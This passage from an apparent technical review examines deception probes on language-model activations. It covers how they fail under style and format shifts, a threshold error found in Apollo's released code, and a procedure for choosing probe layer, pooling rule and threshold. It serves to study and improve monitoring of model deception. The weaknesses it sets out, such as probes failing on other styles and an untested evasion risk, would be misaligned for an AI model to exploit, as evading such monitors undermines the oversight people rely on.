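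The experiment can't show what caused the change. The fixed sentence removed the model's reasoning as well as its formatting, and each pooling rule had its own trained probe. The test questions also came from more than one dataset, and knowing only each question's dataset was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.946. The main result covers one small model and one fixed sentence. In earlier exploratory tests on Gemma-2-9B, the fixed sentence hardly changed the result for whole replies. The experiment is still a good reason to report which tokens a probe averaged, because that choice reversed the apparent effect of the format.

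### Changes of style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied a simpler change, a shift in writing style. Kumar used system prompts to instruct Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to answer factual questions honestly or falsely. Probes at the last token of the answer had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary text. Kumar then tested them on eight other styles, including pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose.

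Paper Notes' summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* gives the averages for two of the models:

| Styles in training | Styles in the test | AUROC, 4B model | AUROC, 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | All eight new styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Ordinary text and four new styles | The other four | 0.979 | 0.983 |

On the largest model, the original probe did no better than guessing, but training on four styles restored almost all of its accuracy on the other four. The gains are approximate because the rows average over different styles, but this difference can't explain the whole gain on the 27B model. The original probe averaged 0.485 over eight styles there, so even if four of them had scored zero, the other four could have averaged at most 0.97.

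The probe in both rows reads the last token, so a better training set fixed the problem without changing the token position. However, the probes may still have learned to detect the instruction. According to Paper Notes, the models correctly answered 29% to 41% of the questions they were told to answer falsely, and the probes couldn't distinguish these failed lies from successful ones.

Kumar also tested whether choosing the wrong layer explains why a probe trained on one kind of deception often fails on another. The test compared three probes:

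- The original probe read the layer that was best for its own training data.
- A copy with the same weights read the layer that was best for the new kind of deception.
- A new probe trained on the original data at that second layer.

Overall, changing the layer lowered AUROC by 0.048 on the 12B model and 0.028 on the 27B model, and gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 remained. If the wrong layer were the main problem, the new probe should have done much better than the original. Kumar concludes that the two kinds of deception lie along different directions in the activations.

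This is good evidence that the layer isn't the cause of the poor transfer, but the test covered only one alternative layer for each transfer. The best layer for a probe trained on the new kind of deception isn't necessarily the best for one trained on the old kind. The layer can affect transfer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, moving one probe from layer 4 to layer 22 made it much better on some kinds of lie and much worse on others.

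Developers can also try to remove the surface features that a probe has learned. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* found that the directions probes weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of the training data, while more abstract directions transferred better. The researchers used a language model to pick the directions that looked likely to transfer, then trained probes on those alone. This closed 78% of the gap to a best-case probe on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on deliberate underperformance.

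### Setting the threshold

A threshold is valid only for the reading span and pooling rule that produced the scores. Apollo Research reported that its deception probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could match this result only by copying an apparent mistake in Apollo's released code.

The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should have been the average score that only 1% of harmless replies exceeded. Instead, the code pooled the token scores from all those replies and used the value that 1% of tokens exceeded. With the correct threshold, detection on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake didn't affect AUROC.

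The mistake made the threshold too low, which may be surprising because averages usually vary less than individual scores. If token scores have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, 1% of them are more than $2.33\sigma$ above the mean, while 1% of 100-token averages are more than $0.233\sigma$ above it. A threshold set on tokens would then be much too high for averages, and the probe would miss more deception.

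Differences in length can have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmless replies, of which 970 have 200 tokens and 30 have only three. The short ones make up 3% of the replies but less than 0.05% of the tokens. If they all have high scores, they hardly affect a threshold based on tokens, and the probe may flag all 30. A few very high-scoring tokens could also raise some replies' averages without changing the token threshold much. Cooney and colleagues don't say which of these happened, but they do point out that Apollo had found its threshold unstable, because small changes such as using a different layer caused large changes in detection.

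Changing the pooling rule after setting the threshold can greatly increase false positives. If each harmless token has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a probe that takes the maximum score over 100 tokens will flag about 63% of harmless replies. The developer therefore has to set the threshold using the complete monitor, including any rescaling of the activations and any moving average.

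The harmless texts should resemble the ones the monitor will run on. Bajwa and Poesio warn that a threshold for texts like the training data isn't comparable with one for new kinds of text. The sample also has to be large enough to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. If 10 out of 1,000 harmless replies exceed the threshold, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 out of 10,000, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%.

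### A procedure and a worked case

These results suggest the following procedure for a developer who wants to choose a location and test it:

1. Define the target and mark the tokens where it could show. Leave out words that give away the label, and template tokens unless there is a reason to read them.
2. Run a layer sweep and find every layer whose score is within the noise of the best.
3. Take a few layers from across that plateau and compare them, with several pooling rules, on labelled data of a different kind.
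4. Fix the layer, span and pooling rule, then set the threshold on ordinary harmless texts.
5. Test the finished monitor on formats that played no part in the earlier steps.

A developer who wants to use Bajwa and Poesio's data to detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B's replies should have the probe read only those replies. In one of their training examples, the reply makes up 7 of the conversation's 56 tokens.

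Scores are nearly flat from layer 11 to layer 20, so choosing the layer with the highest score would be almost arbitrary. Kumar's probes were nearly perfect on ordinary text in all four models, yet the best layers were at depths of 0.31, 0.97, 0.48 and 0.44. Layers 12, 16 and 20 would be sensible candidates. Layer 16 is a good default because the layers on both sides of it also work, and it is further than layer 12 from the early layers, where truth probes can fail on negated statements.

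The next step is to compare probes on other data. Bajwa and Poesio published these results for layer 12, and the developer would need to run the same tests at layers 16 and 20.

| Probe at layer 12 | AUROC, held-out facts | AUROC, identical replies | AUROC, role-play | Role-play lies caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 | 1.1% |
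| Difference of means, mean | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 | 1.6% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 | 1.1% |
| Logistic regression, mean | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 | 7.8% |
| Attention | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 | 4.9% |

The top three probes all have an AUROC of 1.000 on the held-out facts, so those facts can't be used to choose among them. The difference of means with averaging scores highest on the dataset where honest and deceptive replies are identical, but that dataset has only 54 examples and closely resembles the training data. The role-play dataset is a better guide to new text because it has 742 examples and different replies for the two classes. Logistic regression with averaging scores highest there, although its 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.74 overlaps with those of three other probes.

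The developer should also compare probes on the measure that will matter in use. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy test on arithmetic questions, the difference-of-means probe at the last token and the attention probe had similar AUROCs. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the difference-of-means probe caught 20.0% of sycophantic replies and the attention probe only 5.0%.

For deception, the best probe in the table caught 7.8% of role-play lies (about 29 of 371) at a 1% false-positive rate. If layers 16 and 20 did no better, the developer should stop before setting a threshold for deployment. Natarajan's and Kumar's results suggest that more varied training data would then help more than searching longer for the right layer.

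If a later version did well enough, the developer would set its threshold on several thousand ordinary replies from the same model, then test it on new formats. Rewriting the test conversations in other styles is an easy way to start. Tests should also include longer replies, short fixed answers, and harmless text that resembles deception. Natarajan and colleagues' usual probe flagged many pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful answer from a model instructed to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation.

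Two controls can reveal shortcuts. A simple classifier that counts words in the same reading span shows how much of the probe's accuracy the visible text could explain. The developer can also run the probe on tokens before the point where the two versions of a matched pair first differ. Causal attention makes the activations there identical, so the AUROC should be 0.5, and any other result points to a mistake in preparing the data.

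The final test has to use data that played no part in choosing the location and that differs enough from that data to be informative. Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe for high-stakes situations caught 94.4% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate on held-out texts similar to its training data, but only 7.3% in real conversations. These tests also don't measure how well a probe would work against a user or model that deliberately tries to evade it.
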